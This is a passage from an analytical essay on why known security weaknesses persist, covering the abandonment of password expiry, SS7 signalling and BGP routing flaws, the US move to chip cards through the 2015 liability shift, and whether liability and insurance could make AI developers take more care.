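The next edition of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) turned the advice against periodic password changes into a prohibition. It says organisations "shall not" make users change passwords periodically, and in these documents "shall not" is a requirement, while "should not" is a recommendation. Organisations must still force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. The requirement applies to US government systems, and private companies may choose to adopt it.

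Companies that handle card payments must follow the card industry's security standard, PCI DSS. According to Habib and colleagues, PCI DSS and the international standard ISO 27002 both still recommended regular password changes in 2018. Version 4.0 of PCI DSS, from 2022, still requires a change every 90 days where a password is the only check at login, but it accepts continuous analysis of each account's risk as a substitute. A company can therefore satisfy both NIST and the card industry if it adds a second check or the risk analysis. A company with neither cannot, because PCI DSS requires it to expire passwords and doing so breaks NIST's rule.

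### Three years after the German reversal

The best evidence of how quickly companies respond to changed advice comes from Germany. Gerlitz and colleagues had data from a survey of companies in autumn 2019, just before the BSI changed its advice, and repeated the survey in 2020, 2022 and 2023. The four samples were small (54, 52, 63 and 80 respondents) and consisted mostly of different people.

In 2019, 72 per cent of survey respondents described a password policy that included expiry. By January 2023, 45 per cent said their company still forced regular changes. The fall was probably steeper than these figures suggest, because the 2019 survey only asked people to describe their policy, and some may have forgotten to mention expiry. The 2023 survey asked the same question, which gave a figure of 35 per cent, and then asked about expiry directly, which raised it to 45. The share of companies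 requiring changes every 90 days fell from 33 per cent to 6 per cent. Some firms had lengthened the interval instead of dropping the rule. One respondent wrote, "We went from 90 days to 1 year."

If the flaw was published in 2010, expiry stopped being dominant among these companies 9 to 13 years later. This may not be true of German companies in general, because the researchers recruited through the BSI's own newsletter. Its readers were unusually likely to hear about the new advice, yet in 2020 a quarter of them still hadn't, eight months after the change. Gerlitz and colleagues point out that the sample could also be biased the other way, because people who care a lot about security may keep any measure that might help.

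In 2023, 36 respondents explained why their company still had the rule. Security was the most common reason, with 17 responses. About half of these were vague about how the rule helped, and the others mostly mentioned dangers such as employees using the same password elsewhere. Another 12 respondents cited demands: four from chief executives or internal policies, three from customers and five from official requirements. One chief executive had insisted on expiry against the advice of the company's security department. A respondent whose company was already abolishing the rule wrote that the auditor still had to be convinced.

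Four respondents said they had no alternative yet, which the BSI's advice allows for. The BSI tells companies to detect stolen passwords by other means, such as checking for simultaneous logins from different places, and to consider regular changes only if they can't. Of the 66 people who described their company's checks in 2023, 25 said there were no technical checks, often for lack of money, time or staff. Some of the companies in the 45 per cent were therefore following the new advice. Gerlitz and colleagues describe the BSI's guidance on detection as very vague, which probably made it harder to follow.

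American administrators gave similar explanations in *Investigating the Password Policy Practices of Website Administrators*, an interview study by Sahin, Al Roomi and colleagues. Seven of the 11 people they spoke to in 2021 and 2022 still expired passwords, and six of those had chosen 90 days because existing standards recommended it. One was following an old edition of NIST's guidelines, more than four years after NIST had reversed its position. Eleven interviews are too few to show how common this was, but they show how a withdrawn rule can survive in policies copied from it.

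Much of this persistence comes from writing the rule into formal requirements. A company that must satisfy customers, officials and auditors can't drop password expiry until they all stop asking for it, even though the rule may look like the company's own choice. Employees lose the hours spent changing passwords, but the manager who abolishes the rule risks being blamed for the next break-in. Formal requirements can also help remove a rule. German companies can obtain a security certificate based on the BSI's handbook, which lasts three years with yearly audits, so a change in the handbook should reach every certified company within three years.

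### Why a security rule is hard to refute

The most common reason the German respondents gave, that expiry adds security, is hard to disprove. Herley (2016) explains why in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. Going without a break-in doesn't show that an account's protection was strong enough, although a break-in would show that it was too weak. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but that didn't prove the password was safe.

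Herley argues that no observation can refute the claim that a security measure is necessary. To refute it, someone would have to find a system that lacks the measure and will still avoid harm. But nobody can observe that a system will avoid harm, because that depends on everything that will happen to it in future. By contrast, a single break-in at a system with the measure is enough to refute the claim that the measure is *sufficient*.

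As a result, Herley argues, security advice can only grow, since each new attack is a reason to add a measure but a period without attacks is never a reason to remove one. The advice can eventually become impossible to follow. Herley's lecture *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) describes a user with 100 accounts who follows the common advice to choose strong random passwords and never reuse them. At 40 bits of randomness each, the passwords come to 4,000 bits, and remembering which belongs to which account takes another 524. The total is equivalent to memorising 1,361 digits of pi.

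The claim that a company without password expiry will suffer a break-in can never be proved wrong, because the break-in could always come later. Adding a deadline, such as two years, makes the claim testable, but people who defend security rules rarely give one.

Expiry is a good test of the argument because the authorities eventually withdrew it, even though no one had refuted the claim that it was necessary. Zhang and colleagues tested the narrower claim that a new password is sufficient to shut out an intruder who knows the old one, and found more than 3,000 accounts where it failed. Chiasson and van Oorschot calculated the largest benefit that expiry could have against guessing, which required no observations of break-ins. Others measured the hours that employees lost. An authority could compare the small benefit with the lost hours and drop the rule, without having to prove that anyone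 was safe without it.

Herley's statement that "no possible observation" can justify removing a measure is logically correct but too strong as a prediction. NIST has dropped measures from its advice as well as added them. The 2025 edition bans password expiry, rules requiring a mix of letters, digits and symbols, and security questions such as the name of a first pet. It also adds requirements, including a minimum of 15 characters for a password that is the only check at login.

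The argument is more convincing for the German companies that kept the rule. Researchers could test password expiry because its supporters had said what it was supposed to do to an intruder. They could not test a purpose as vague as "some security", the phrase one German respondent used.

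## Telephone and internet routing that trusts every network

A company can switch off password expiry on its own. Telephone and internet operators have less freedom to change their systems, because a network is worth little unless it connects to everyone else's. Both industries still depend on protocols, or shared rules for exchanging messages, from a time when there were few operators and they mostly trusted one another. Specialists have warned publicly about the telephone protocol since 2008 and about internet routing since 1989. Internet operators have since fixed a good part of their problem, but telephone operators have fixed much less of theirs.

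### How a telephone network finds a subscriber

Signalling System 7, or SS7, dates from the 1970s, when many countries had a single telephone company, often a state monopoly. It carries the messages that networks exchange to connect a call. Mobile phones made connecting calls harder because a subscriber may be anywhere in the world, so each home network keeps a record of which network is serving each phone. When a German customer lands in Spain and switches on her phone, the Spanish network reports this to the German one, which updates its record and starts sending her calls and texts to Spain.

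The German operator accepts the report because it arrived over the signalling network. SS7 has no built-in way to verify who sent a message, or whether the sender has a legitimate reason to send messages about that subscriber. This was reasonable when the only senders were a few telephone companies that knew each other. Today hundreds of operators have access, as do companies that buy it from them, and any of them can send a false message that passes for a genuine one.

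In comments to the American telecoms regulator, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group in Washington, said that someone who misuses SS7 can find a phone's location, disrupt its service, block or read its texts, and redirect or listen to its calls (EPIC, 2024). Thieves can use the texts because many banks and websites send login codes that way.

In December 2008 the German researcher Tobias Engel showed a hacker conference in Berlin that he could locate mobile phones through SS7. At the same annual conference in 2014, Engel and another German researcher, Karsten Nohl, separately showed that outsiders could also intercept calls and texts. In January 2017, criminals who already had the online banking passwords of some German customers used SS7 to divert the text-message codes that the banks required for transfers. The mobile operator O2-Telefónica confirmed the thefts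 to the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung that May.

The flaw has therefore been public for at least 18 years, but it is less clear whether operators have a better alternative. CTIA, the American mobile industry's trade group, says that 4G and 5G networks do not use SS7 and that good practice and new investment have dealt with the weakness, according to Claims Journal's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, replies that a phone reverts to SS7 whenever it roams onto a 2G or 3G network or contacts someone on one. Diameter, the protocol that replaced SS7 in 4G, has many of the same problems. The newest 5G systems let operators authenticate each other's messages, but only if the networks at both ends have those systems.

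### Why operators go on accepting the messages

An operator that refused every message it could not authenticate would cut off its own customers when they travelled, along with callers on any network that had not upgraded. Each operator must therefore stay compatible with the connected network that is slowest to upgrade. It can still reject implausible messages, such as a query about a subscriber from a network with no legitimate need for the information, but a false message that resembles ordinary roaming traffic may get through.

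Old networks also stay in service for years after better ones arrive. Many older phones, alarms and payment terminals work only on 2G or 3G, and their owners have little reason to replace them to improve signalling security.

The operator pays for the filters, but its subscribers suffer most of the harm. In the German thefts, the money came out of subscribers' bank accounts. Location tracking is even less likely to hurt the operator, because people who are tracked see no sign of it and do not complain. Operators therefore have little motive to stop tracking and little information about how often it happens.

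Some parties benefit from the weakness. Operators earn money by selling access to the signalling network, and surveillance companies use that access on behalf of governments. *EFF Raises SS7 and Diameter Concerns at FCC* (Communications Daily, 2024) reports that the EFF told the regulator these companies exploit SS7 for foreign government customers. A government that tracks people this way has a reason not to press for a repair, although no public evidence shows how much this has delayed one.

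The case for leaving SS7 mostly alone is fairly strong for login codes. A bank can stop sending codes by text far more cheaply than the world's operators can rebuild their signalling, and the thieves in Germany also needed the customers' passwords. If old networks are going to close anyway, money spent on securing them may be wasted. But leaving SS7 alone does not protect a journalist or dissident whom a foreign government wants to find, because that person cannot use a phone without revealing their location to some network.

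### Advice in America and a ban in Britain

In 2017 an advisory council recommended that American carriers filter signalling traffic and authenticate it between networks. That August the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) encouraged carriers to follow the advice but did not require it. Seven years later, the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Requests Comment on Implementation of Measures* (2024) asked what carriers had done and how they were preventing people from using the signalling protocols SS7 and Diameter to track phones. The Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted compulsory audits. No binding rule appears to have followed by late 2026.

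Another part of the government had stronger evidence and kept it from the public. In June 2022 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) received a 111-page report it had commissioned. The report dealt largely with SS7 and found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American networks. CISA shared it with other agencies and members of Congress. EPIC requested a copy in 2024, sued for it in 2025 and published a redacted version in November 2026.

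CISA said it had not adopted the recommendations because the report lacked the information needed to verify its technical claims. Kevin Briggs, a former senior official who had helped commission the report, told Bloomberg News that it was kept secret because his superiors feared publication would damage the agency's relationship with the telephone industry. Both explanations could be true, but if CISA doubted the claims, publishing them would have let outside specialists check them.

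Senator Ron Wyden argued that earlier publication would have given Congress time to prevent the Salt Typhoon break-ins, in which suspected Chinese hackers got into at least nine American telecoms and broadband companies. His claim goes further than the evidence on SS7, because two former officials told Bloomberg that the hackers did not use SS7 to get in, though one said they had used it for some early reconnaissance.

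Britain went beyond advice in April 2025, when its communications regulator, Ofcom (2025), banned the leasing of *Global Titles*. These are addresses for sending and receiving signalling messages, which operators create from telephone numbers and had been leasing to other companies. *Global Titles and Mobile Network Security*, Ofcom's consultation from July 2024, found that British Global Titles were among the most significant and persistent sources of malicious signalling in the world. People had used them to track phones and intercept login codes. Ofcom judged the industry's voluntary code of conduct for leasing ineffective.

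The ban removes one source of attacks, and it may benefit people in other countries as much as people in Britain. A separate law covers British operators' defences against messages from abroad. But a surveillance company that loses a British address can look for one somewhere else, and some attackers don't need to lease an address at all. *Enea identifies SilentAir spying on Asian mobile operators* (Daws, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the security company Enea described a group that had compromised equipment inside Asian mobile operators and intercepted texts to selected subscribers, including login codes. Enea sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in publicising them. Still, an honest operator can have intruders in its equipment, and SS7 gives the networks that exchange messages with it no way to tell whether it does.

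### How YouTube went missing for two hours

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. They use the Border Gateway Protocol, or BGP, to announce which blocks of internet addresses they can reach. Each network passes its neighbours' announcements on to others, adding itself to the path listed in each one. BGP has no built-in check that the network at the start of the path has any right to the addresses.

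On 24 February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a route to 256 of YouTube's addresses. YouTube was announcing the same addresses as part of a larger block of 1,024, but routers follow the narrowest announcement that covers an address, so Pakistan Telecom's took priority. The company needed the announcement only inside Pakistan. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* recounts that its provider, PCCW Global, passed it on to the rest of the internet, and networks around the world began sending YouTube's traffic to Pakistan.

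According to Refice's timeline in *YouTube Prefix Hijacking*, YouTube became unreachable at 18:47 UTC. At 20:07 the company announced the narrower block of addresses itself to compete with the false announcement, and service was back to normal at 21:03.

CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube*, an analysis from the time, attributed the problem to transitive trust. PCCW trusted its customer, and the other networks trusted PCCW. A provider can prevent this by keeping a list of the addresses each customer may announce and rejecting the rest. But the provider has to maintain the list, and most of the benefit goes to strangers, such as YouTube's users in other countries.

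Specialists knew about the danger long before. In April 1989, two months before the first specification of BGP came out, Steven Bellovin of AT&T Bell Laboratories published *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite*. The paper described routing attacks that exploit flaws in the internet's protocols themselves, which would remain even if the software were perfectly written.

### Signing the whole path or only its origin

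The most thorough remedy is for each network to digitally sign an announcement before passing it on, so that the recipient can verify every step. Researchers published such designs from 2000 onwards. *Routing Security* (Bellovin, 2009), a lecture on the field's history, summed up the result as "no adoption". The internet's standards body approved a version called BGPsec in 2017, but hardly any network uses it.

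Checking so many signatures could overload routers, but partial adoption was a worse obstacle. Suppose an announcement crosses four networks, and each has independently adopted path signing with a probability of one half. The chance that all four have signed is (1/2)⁴, or about 6 per cent. Even with 90 per cent adoption, it is only 66 per cent. The first networks to adopt path signing therefore get almost no benefit from it.

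The Resource Public Key Infrastructure, or RPKI, checks much less. Regional registries track who holds which internet addresses, and in 2011 they began issuing certificates to the holders. A holder can use its certificate to sign a record stating which network may announce a block of addresses, and how narrow the announcement may be. Other networks compare announcements with these records. An announcement that matches a record is *valid*, one that conflicts with a record is *invalid*, and one that no record covers is *not found*. Networks that filter announcements reject the invalid ones and accept the rest.

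If YouTube had signed such a record, Pakistan Telecom's announcement would have been invalid. PCCW could have rejected it automatically, and if PCCW had not, the networks beyond it could have.

Path signing needs every network on the path to take part, but a single network that filters is enough to stop a false announcement travelling along that path. If a path crosses four networks and each has a one-half chance of filtering, at least one of them stops the announcement about 94 per cent of the time. If the chance is only one quarter, the figure is still 68 per cent. Real announcements spread along many paths at once, so the actual protection is weaker, but filtering becomes useful at a much lower level of adoption than path signing does.

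RPKI checks only the network where a route announcement originates, so an announcement can pass the check and still send traffic through the wrong network.

### How far RPKI has spread

Signed records now cover most of the internet. IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* found that 70.3 per cent of address blocks in use had valid announcements in September 2026, up from 54.0 per cent a year earlier. Among individual addresses in IPv4, the older numbering system, the share was 65.0 per cent.

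Much of the increase came from China, where the share of IPv4 addresses in valid announcements rose from 3.7 to 83.0 per cent. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* traces this to the national registry, which began publishing records for the country's main internet providers in April 2026. Outside China the share rose by 5.2 percentage points, slightly less than in the year before.

Filtering is much less common. *Routing security in APAC* (2026), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, reports filtering at 26.6 per cent of measurement points worldwide in February 2026. The figure was 61.3 per cent in the registry region that includes the United States and Canada, and 13.2 per cent in Asia-Pacific.

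Operators sign first because signing is fairly safe, although a faulty record once took North Korea's tiny internet offline. Filtering is riskier because it may block traffic that a network's customers want. The Internet Society's *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* supports this concern, attributing more than 96 per cent of invalid announcements to innocent configuration errors. Some of these come from arrangements that operators need and set up on purpose.

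Even so, invalid announcements don't spread far. IPinfo counted how many of the routers that feed two public monitoring systems each announcement reached. A typical valid one reached 596 routers, one with no record reached 595, and an invalid one reached two. This probably overstates the effect of filtering, since some invalid announcements are local mistakes that would never have spread widely. Kentik's more cautious finding is that invalid announcements rarely reach more than a third of the internet.

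A minority of networks can have this effect because it includes the largest carriers. NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* gives most of the credit to the "tier-1" companies, the backbone carriers that connect other networks to each other. When one of these carriers rejects a false announcement, it does not pass the announcement on to the smaller networks that depend on it.

*RoVista+* (Chung, 2026) tested which networks filter invalid routes themselves and which are protected by a carrier that filters. The research team published a record that made its own announcement of a block of addresses it owned invalid, then watched which of 21,827 networks could no longer reach the block. Networks that filter for themselves lost contact at different times, because each fetches new records on its own schedule, while networks behind a filtering carrier lost contact together. For example,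 94 networks behind the American provider Comcast lost contact at the same time. In total, 2,942 networks had protection, and only 1,127 of them did their own filtering.

The same project found that a new record takes one to two hours to have its full effect. The YouTube outage lasted about that long, so a victim who signs a record only after the trouble starts may get little help from it.

Whether the lag for BGP has ended depends on the measure. The share of announced IPv4 blocks with valid records passed half in 2024, 35 years after Bellovin's warning. But most networks still do not do their own filtering, and the rest of the path remains largely unchecked after 37 years.

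### Why internet routing moved further

An internet address holder can sign an RPKI record without waiting for anyone else. Each network that filters routes using these records then gives the holder some protection, and networks that don't use RPKI carry the holder's traffic as before. By contrast, a telephone operator that required authentication for signalling would lose contact with every operator that had not adopted it.

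Signing brought little benefit at first, because a signed record has no effect until other networks use it to filter routes. That helps explain why signed records took 13 years from the first certificates to cover half of all announced address blocks. But signing cost little and cut nobody off, so early adopters could wait for the others. A few large carriers could also filter routes for all the networks that connect through them, and the Chinese registry could sign for most of a country within months. No single company or registry has that much power over telephone signalling. Ofcom can forbid British operators to lease addresses, but it can't stop leases elsewhere.

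Partial adoption can't be the whole explanation, though, because an operator that installs good SS7 filters protects its own subscribers whatever other operators do. The difference is partly in who notices a failure. When YouTube vanished, the company knew within minutes and had a strong reason to prevent a repeat. When someone tracks a phone, the subscriber usually never finds out, so the operator gets little credit for preventing it or blame for allowing it. A fix spreads without compulsion only if it rewards the party that pays for it before most others adopt it.

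Internet operators are now trying the same approach on the rest of the path. In a scheme called ASPA, a network signs a list of the providers that carry its traffic, and other networks can use the list to reject some false paths. Like RPKI's other records, these lists are useful before every network has one. The number of networks publishing them rose from 87 to 556 during 2025, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026). *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them* (Zhang, 2026) reports that it had reached 4,136 by 16 November 2026. For comparison, more than 52,000 networks appeared in the older kind of record at the end of 2025.

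## Magnetic stripe payment cards in the United States

For decades, American banks bore most of the losses from counterfeit payment cards, but shops would have had to buy most of the equipment to prevent those losses. Neither had much reason to act alone, so the magnetic stripe stayed in use long after other countries had moved to chips. In 2015 the card networks changed who paid for the fraud. By 2022 chips handled nearly 90 per cent of in-person payments by credit card and ordinary debit card.

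### How a thief copies a stripe

The stripe holds the account number, the expiry date, the cardholder's name and a verification code. Sullivan's *The U.S. Adoption of Computer-Chip Payment Cards* explains that the bank computes this code with a secret key when it makes the card. A thief without the key can't work out a valid code for an invented account. But the code never changes, so a thief who has read one stripe can write the same data onto another card, and the bank will receive the same valid code. This takes only a computer and a device that reads and writes stripes.

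Criminals can collect the data one card at a time or by the million. In 2010 police in Las Vegas arrested a man suspected of fitting petrol pumps with devices that had recorded more than 13,000 cards. *A Chip Off the Old Block* (Cooper and Zywicki, 2017) describes how hackers put malicious software on checkout terminals in all 1,797 of Target's American stores and took about 40 million card numbers.

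A chip contains a secret key. For each payment, it uses the key to compute a new code from the card's details and something unique to that payment, such as a serial number. The bank repeats the calculation and checks that it has not received the code before. A thief who records the payment gets a code that the bank will no longer accept. The first chip cards from French banks used a fixed code instead, and criminals learned to make copies that accepted any PIN. The banks switched to changing codes between 2005 and 2008.

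Even a good chip protects a payment only if a terminal reads the chip. Online shops ask for the number printed on the card, and most chip cards still have a stripe.

It is hard to say when specialists accepted that the stripe was inadequate, but France was using chip cards by 1992. Measured from that year, the lag in adopting chips was about 14 years in Britain and more than 24 in the United States, where chip payments made up only about a quarter of in-person card spending in 2016.

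### Britain moves first

British banks began a national rollout of chip cards in October 2003 and aimed to finish by February 2006. Customers had to type a PIN for each purchase, which also made stolen cards harder to use. Losses from lost and stolen cards fell, but counterfeiting losses grew from £97 million in 2005 to £170 million in 2008 because thieves could copy the stripes on British cards and use the copies abroad. The copies worked in fewer places as the rest of Europe switched to chips. Online shops also introduced better checks, and total British card losses fell from £610 million in 2008 to £341 million in 2011, according to Sullivan.

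The United States was the last major market to switch to chip cards, and fraud moved there. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The EMV Chip Card Transition* (2016), the country had about a quarter of the world's card payments by volume from 2003 onwards but about half of the fraud losses. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta (2020) reports that the American rate of in-person fraud was more than three times that of Australia, France or Britain in 2012, 2015 and 2016.

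Cooper and Zywicki argue that a country's best choice depends partly on its telephone network. American terminals almost always contacted the bank before accepting a payment, so the bank could refuse a card reported stolen or a purchase that looked unusual for the cardholder. A chip is more useful where those connections are expensive or unreliable, because the card and terminal can make some checks without the bank. The Kansas City Fed notes that governments elsewhere often drove the change to chips, whereas the US government left it to the payments industry.

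### A replacement nobody wanted to pay for

The consultancy Javelin Strategy & Research estimated that switching the whole country to chip cards would cost $8.65 billion. Pay Magazine's *Countdown to Chip-Card Migration* (2014) breaks this down into $6.75 billion for 15 million shop terminals, $1.4 billion for 1.3 billion cards and $500 million for 360,000 cash machines. The shop terminals would cost $450 each on average. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) puts counterfeit card fraud at $3.05 billion in 2015, or about $203 per terminal.

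A shop that replaces one average terminal spends $450 to prevent at most $203 of fraud a year. The shop itself saves almost nothing, because its customers' banks were already covering most of that fraud. A bank that issues chip cards also gains almost nothing if terminals read only stripes, so shops and banks each do best by waiting for the other to switch first.

If they had all switched together and chips had ended counterfeiting completely, the savings would have covered the $8.65 billion in under three years. With the 62 per cent fall in counterfeiting that Visa (2019) later reported, it would have taken a little over four and a half years. Both figures are optimistic, since they count all fraud as money permanently lost and exclude any that moves elsewhere.

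The case for switching was much weaker a few years earlier. Sullivan estimates that all American card fraud came to $3.4 billion in 2009, or 11 cents for every $100 spent. If counterfeits made up 37 per cent of that, the share Pay Magazine gives for 2014, they cost about $1.3 billion. If the upgrade had reduced counterfeit losses by the same 62 per cent, it would have taken about 11 years to pay for itself, long enough for many of the new terminals to need replacing. Kreditwesen, a German banking journal, gives a higher estimate of $10 to 11 billion for equipment and cards alone, and says the business case had not made sense until recently.

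Cooper and Zywicki go further and call the late American switch an efficient response to costs and benefits. They assume in their model that card networks choose roughly the mix of precautions that a planner acting for everyone would choose. The 2009 figures fit their conclusion fairly well. By 2015 the delay was closer to what Liebowitz and Margolis call third-degree path dependence, because a better arrangement was known and probably worth its cost.

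### The liability shift

In 2011 and 2012 the American card networks announced that on 1 October 2015 they would change who paid when someone used a counterfeit card in a shop. Until then, the bank that had issued the genuine card usually paid. Under the new rule, the shop paid if the genuine card had a chip and the shop's terminal could not read chips. Otherwise the bank still paid.

The rule changed the result in only one of the four combinations, but that gave both banks and shops a reason to adopt chips. A bank that issued chip cards could now pass its counterfeit losses on to any shop with an old terminal. Once most cards had chips, a shop with average losses of $203 a year could avoid them by spending $450, which it would recover in a little over two years. A café that lost only $20 a year could reasonably keep its old terminal. Cooper and Zywicki prefer a liability shift to a compulsory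 switch because it lets each business act on what it knows about its own costs.

The card networks could impose the rule through their contracts with banks and shops. EMV Connection (2017) lists 12 networks that applied it, including Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover, so a shop could not easily avoid the rule by taking different cards.

In September 2015, Visa counted 392,000 American locations that accepted chip cards. A year later, 36 per cent of storefronts accepted them, according to Visa (2016). By June 2019, 80 per cent did, or 3.7 million locations.

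The networks also made concessions to shops. The Fraud Practice's *Visa and American Express Temporarily Ease EMV Chargeback Liability for Merchants* reports that from July 2016 Visa made banks absorb counterfeit losses on payments under $25. From October, banks could charge shops for no more than ten counterfeit payments per card. Both rules lasted until April 2018, and Visa expected them to cut shops' counterfeit losses by 15 per cent.

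Fuel stations got much more time, even though thieves often fitted card-copying devices to pumps. DFS Services' *Merchant Store Owner Fraud Liability Shift Overview* (2015), a leaflet from the Discover network, listed October 2017 as the date the rule would apply to pumps. The Kansas City Fed dates the change to October 2020, and Eaton's *EMV Liability Shift* (2025) refers to a 2021 deadline. Stations therefore had at least three extra years in which they did not have to pay counterfeit claims for pumps with old card readers.

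### Where the fraud went

Counterfeit fraud fell by 14 per cent between 2015 and 2016, to $2.62 billion. Visa later reported that counterfeit fraud had fallen by 62 per cent across all American merchants between September 2015 and March 2019, and by 87 per cent at those that had upgraded.

Visa had promoted the switch, and the Kansas City Fed's figures for ordinary debit cards are less encouraging than Visa's. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, counterfeit fraud fell from 9.0 cents per $100 of in-person spending in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017, then rose to 9.1 cents in 2021. On the debit networks that grew out of cash machines and traditionally ask for a PIN, it fell from 3.2 cents to 1.7. In Australia and France the figure was about 0.1 cents. Visa's numbers include credit cards and stop in 2019, so the fall it reported and the later rise on debit cards may both be real. If the debit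 figures are the better guide, the upgrade paid for itself much more slowly than calculated above.

One likely cause is that cards still have a stripe. A criminal can copy the stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, and a shop's terminal that can't read the chip may accept the stripe instead. The bank generally pays for this fraud, even after the liability shift. The shift gave shops a reason to install chip readers, but it did not require anyone to stop accepting stripes.

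Mastercard is the first network to phase out the stripe. It made stripes optional on new cards in most markets from 2024 and plans to have none on its credit and debit cards by 2033. The phase-out starts later in the United States. According to American Banker's *What magstripe card extinction means for banks*, banks there may leave the stripe off from 2027, and no new Mastercard credit or debit card will have one by 2029.

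Fraud also grew online, where a chip gives no protection. Gerdes and colleagues found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion between 2015 and 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Some of the extra online fraud came from the growth of online shopping itself. In Britain, chips seem to have pushed criminals online, and remote fraud rose from £183 million in 2005 to £328 million in 2008. But Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found no such surge in American debit card data. On networks of the Visa and Mastercard type, remote fraud rose from 14.3 to 16.9 cents per $100 in the two years before the shift, and by less than 2 cents in the two years after it. Hayashi suggests that counterfeiting was still so easy that criminals had little reason to change, and that American companies already had fairly good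 online checks.

### Making the customer pay

Changing who pays can also move losses onto people who can't prevent them. British banks made shops cover disputed payments made without a PIN. If the records showed that someone had entered the right PIN, banks often told customers they must have been careless or involved in the fraud. Anderson, Bond and Murdoch had warned in *Chip and Spin*, soon after chip and PIN went live, that customers stood to lose the most.

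Under the old system, an expert could show that a disputed signature was forged, but customers have no comparable way to prove that they kept a PIN secret. Records of PIN payments could also be wrong. Cambridge researchers showed that a thief could place a small device between a stolen card and the terminal and then type any PIN. The card processed a signature payment, while the terminal recorded a correct PIN. In another case, a bank refused to refund a man after a thief used his card in Turkey, because the merchant had reported a PIN payment. The man obtained the receipt, which showed that the thief had signed.

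American customers have stronger legal protection. Federal rules cap a debit cardholder's loss at $50 if they report a missing card within two business days of noticing it is gone. Even so, cardholders lost 2.5 cents per $100 to in-person debit fraud on networks like Visa's and Mastercard's in 2021, while merchants lost 7.9 cents and banks lost 4.3. The Kansas City Fed could not explain why cardholders' losses had risen when neither the law nor the networks' consumer rules had changed.

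### Would liability work for AI?

Some proposals for AI similarly assume that developers will take more care if they have to pay for the harm their systems cause. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt this because developers will buy insurance. Liability would then make AI safer only if insurers charged careful companies less than careless ones, and Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers largely failed to do this for computer security.

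In 2002, California passed a law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data was stolen. People sued, and companies bought insurance against the legal costs. By 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security hoped that insurers would learn which protections worked and give discounts for them, as fire insurers do for sprinklers. But companies did not report many incidents, and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers. Insurers also relied on questionnaires, which could record that a company used a second check at login but miss the old accounts where nobody had switched it on. Most insurers ended up setting premiums by revenue and industry, so better security did not make insurance cheaper.

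Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to go the same way, because there is even less data on past harm and the systems are harder to assess. A fault in one popular model could also affect many policyholders at once, which gives insurers a reason to exclude or cap the largest risks. They want governments to require audits, tests and incident reports instead. California's AI law SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report risks and safeguards. But Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that it caps financial penalties at $1 million and does not focus on liability.

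Card payments presented few of the difficulties that AI does. Counterfeit fraud was common enough to measure, each case involved a particular transaction, and the card networks could tell whether a terminal read chips. A shop also knew that it needed a chip terminal, which cost about $450. A severe AI accident would be rare and might be hard to trace to any one omission, and AI developers have no equivalent product to buy.

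Trout (2026) responds directly to Schwarcz and Wolff in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although he finished the research before joining it. He says cyber insurers have improved and now scan customers' systems continuously and require protections such as a second check at login. He also argues that crude premiums are better than none, because premiums that rise with how widely a developer deploys its systems make the developer pay more as it takes more risk, even if the insurer can't judge how careful the developer is.

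Trout favours making developers pay for catastrophes without proof of fault. Geistfeld's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* disputes the usual argument for such a rule, which is that AI decisions are so opaque that victims could rarely prove negligence. Trout's precedent is workers' compensation. After American laws made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working practices were also improving for other reasons, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to insurers.

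Others also see a role for liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance alone will not make companies pay for the harm they cause, because insurance probably won't work without liability. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did in the United States, where it went from almost nothing to $16.6 billion. That is a good answer to fears that companies will be unable to buy insurance, but Schwarcz and Wolff complain that the cyber market grew without improving security much. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* supports them, finding that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the infrastructure for verification.

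A large enough accident would also bankrupt the company responsible, leaving victims or taxpayers to pay. Trout accepts this and proposes that AI companies jointly own an insurer, as nuclear operators do, so that each member has a financial reason to make sure the others are careful. He points out that nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which was roughly right. A government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. Insurers can therefore sometimes price a rare danger with very little data, though reactors change far more slowly than AI models.

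## Security audits and compliance checklists

The insurers who sent security questionnaires wanted to know whether each company was secure. Nobody can answer that directly, because it depends on attacks that haven't happened yet, so the insurers asked about things a company could confirm, such as whether logging in required a second check. Security auditors make the same substitution more carefully. They look for evidence that each control on a list is in place, then issue a report or certificate that the company can show to customers and regulators.

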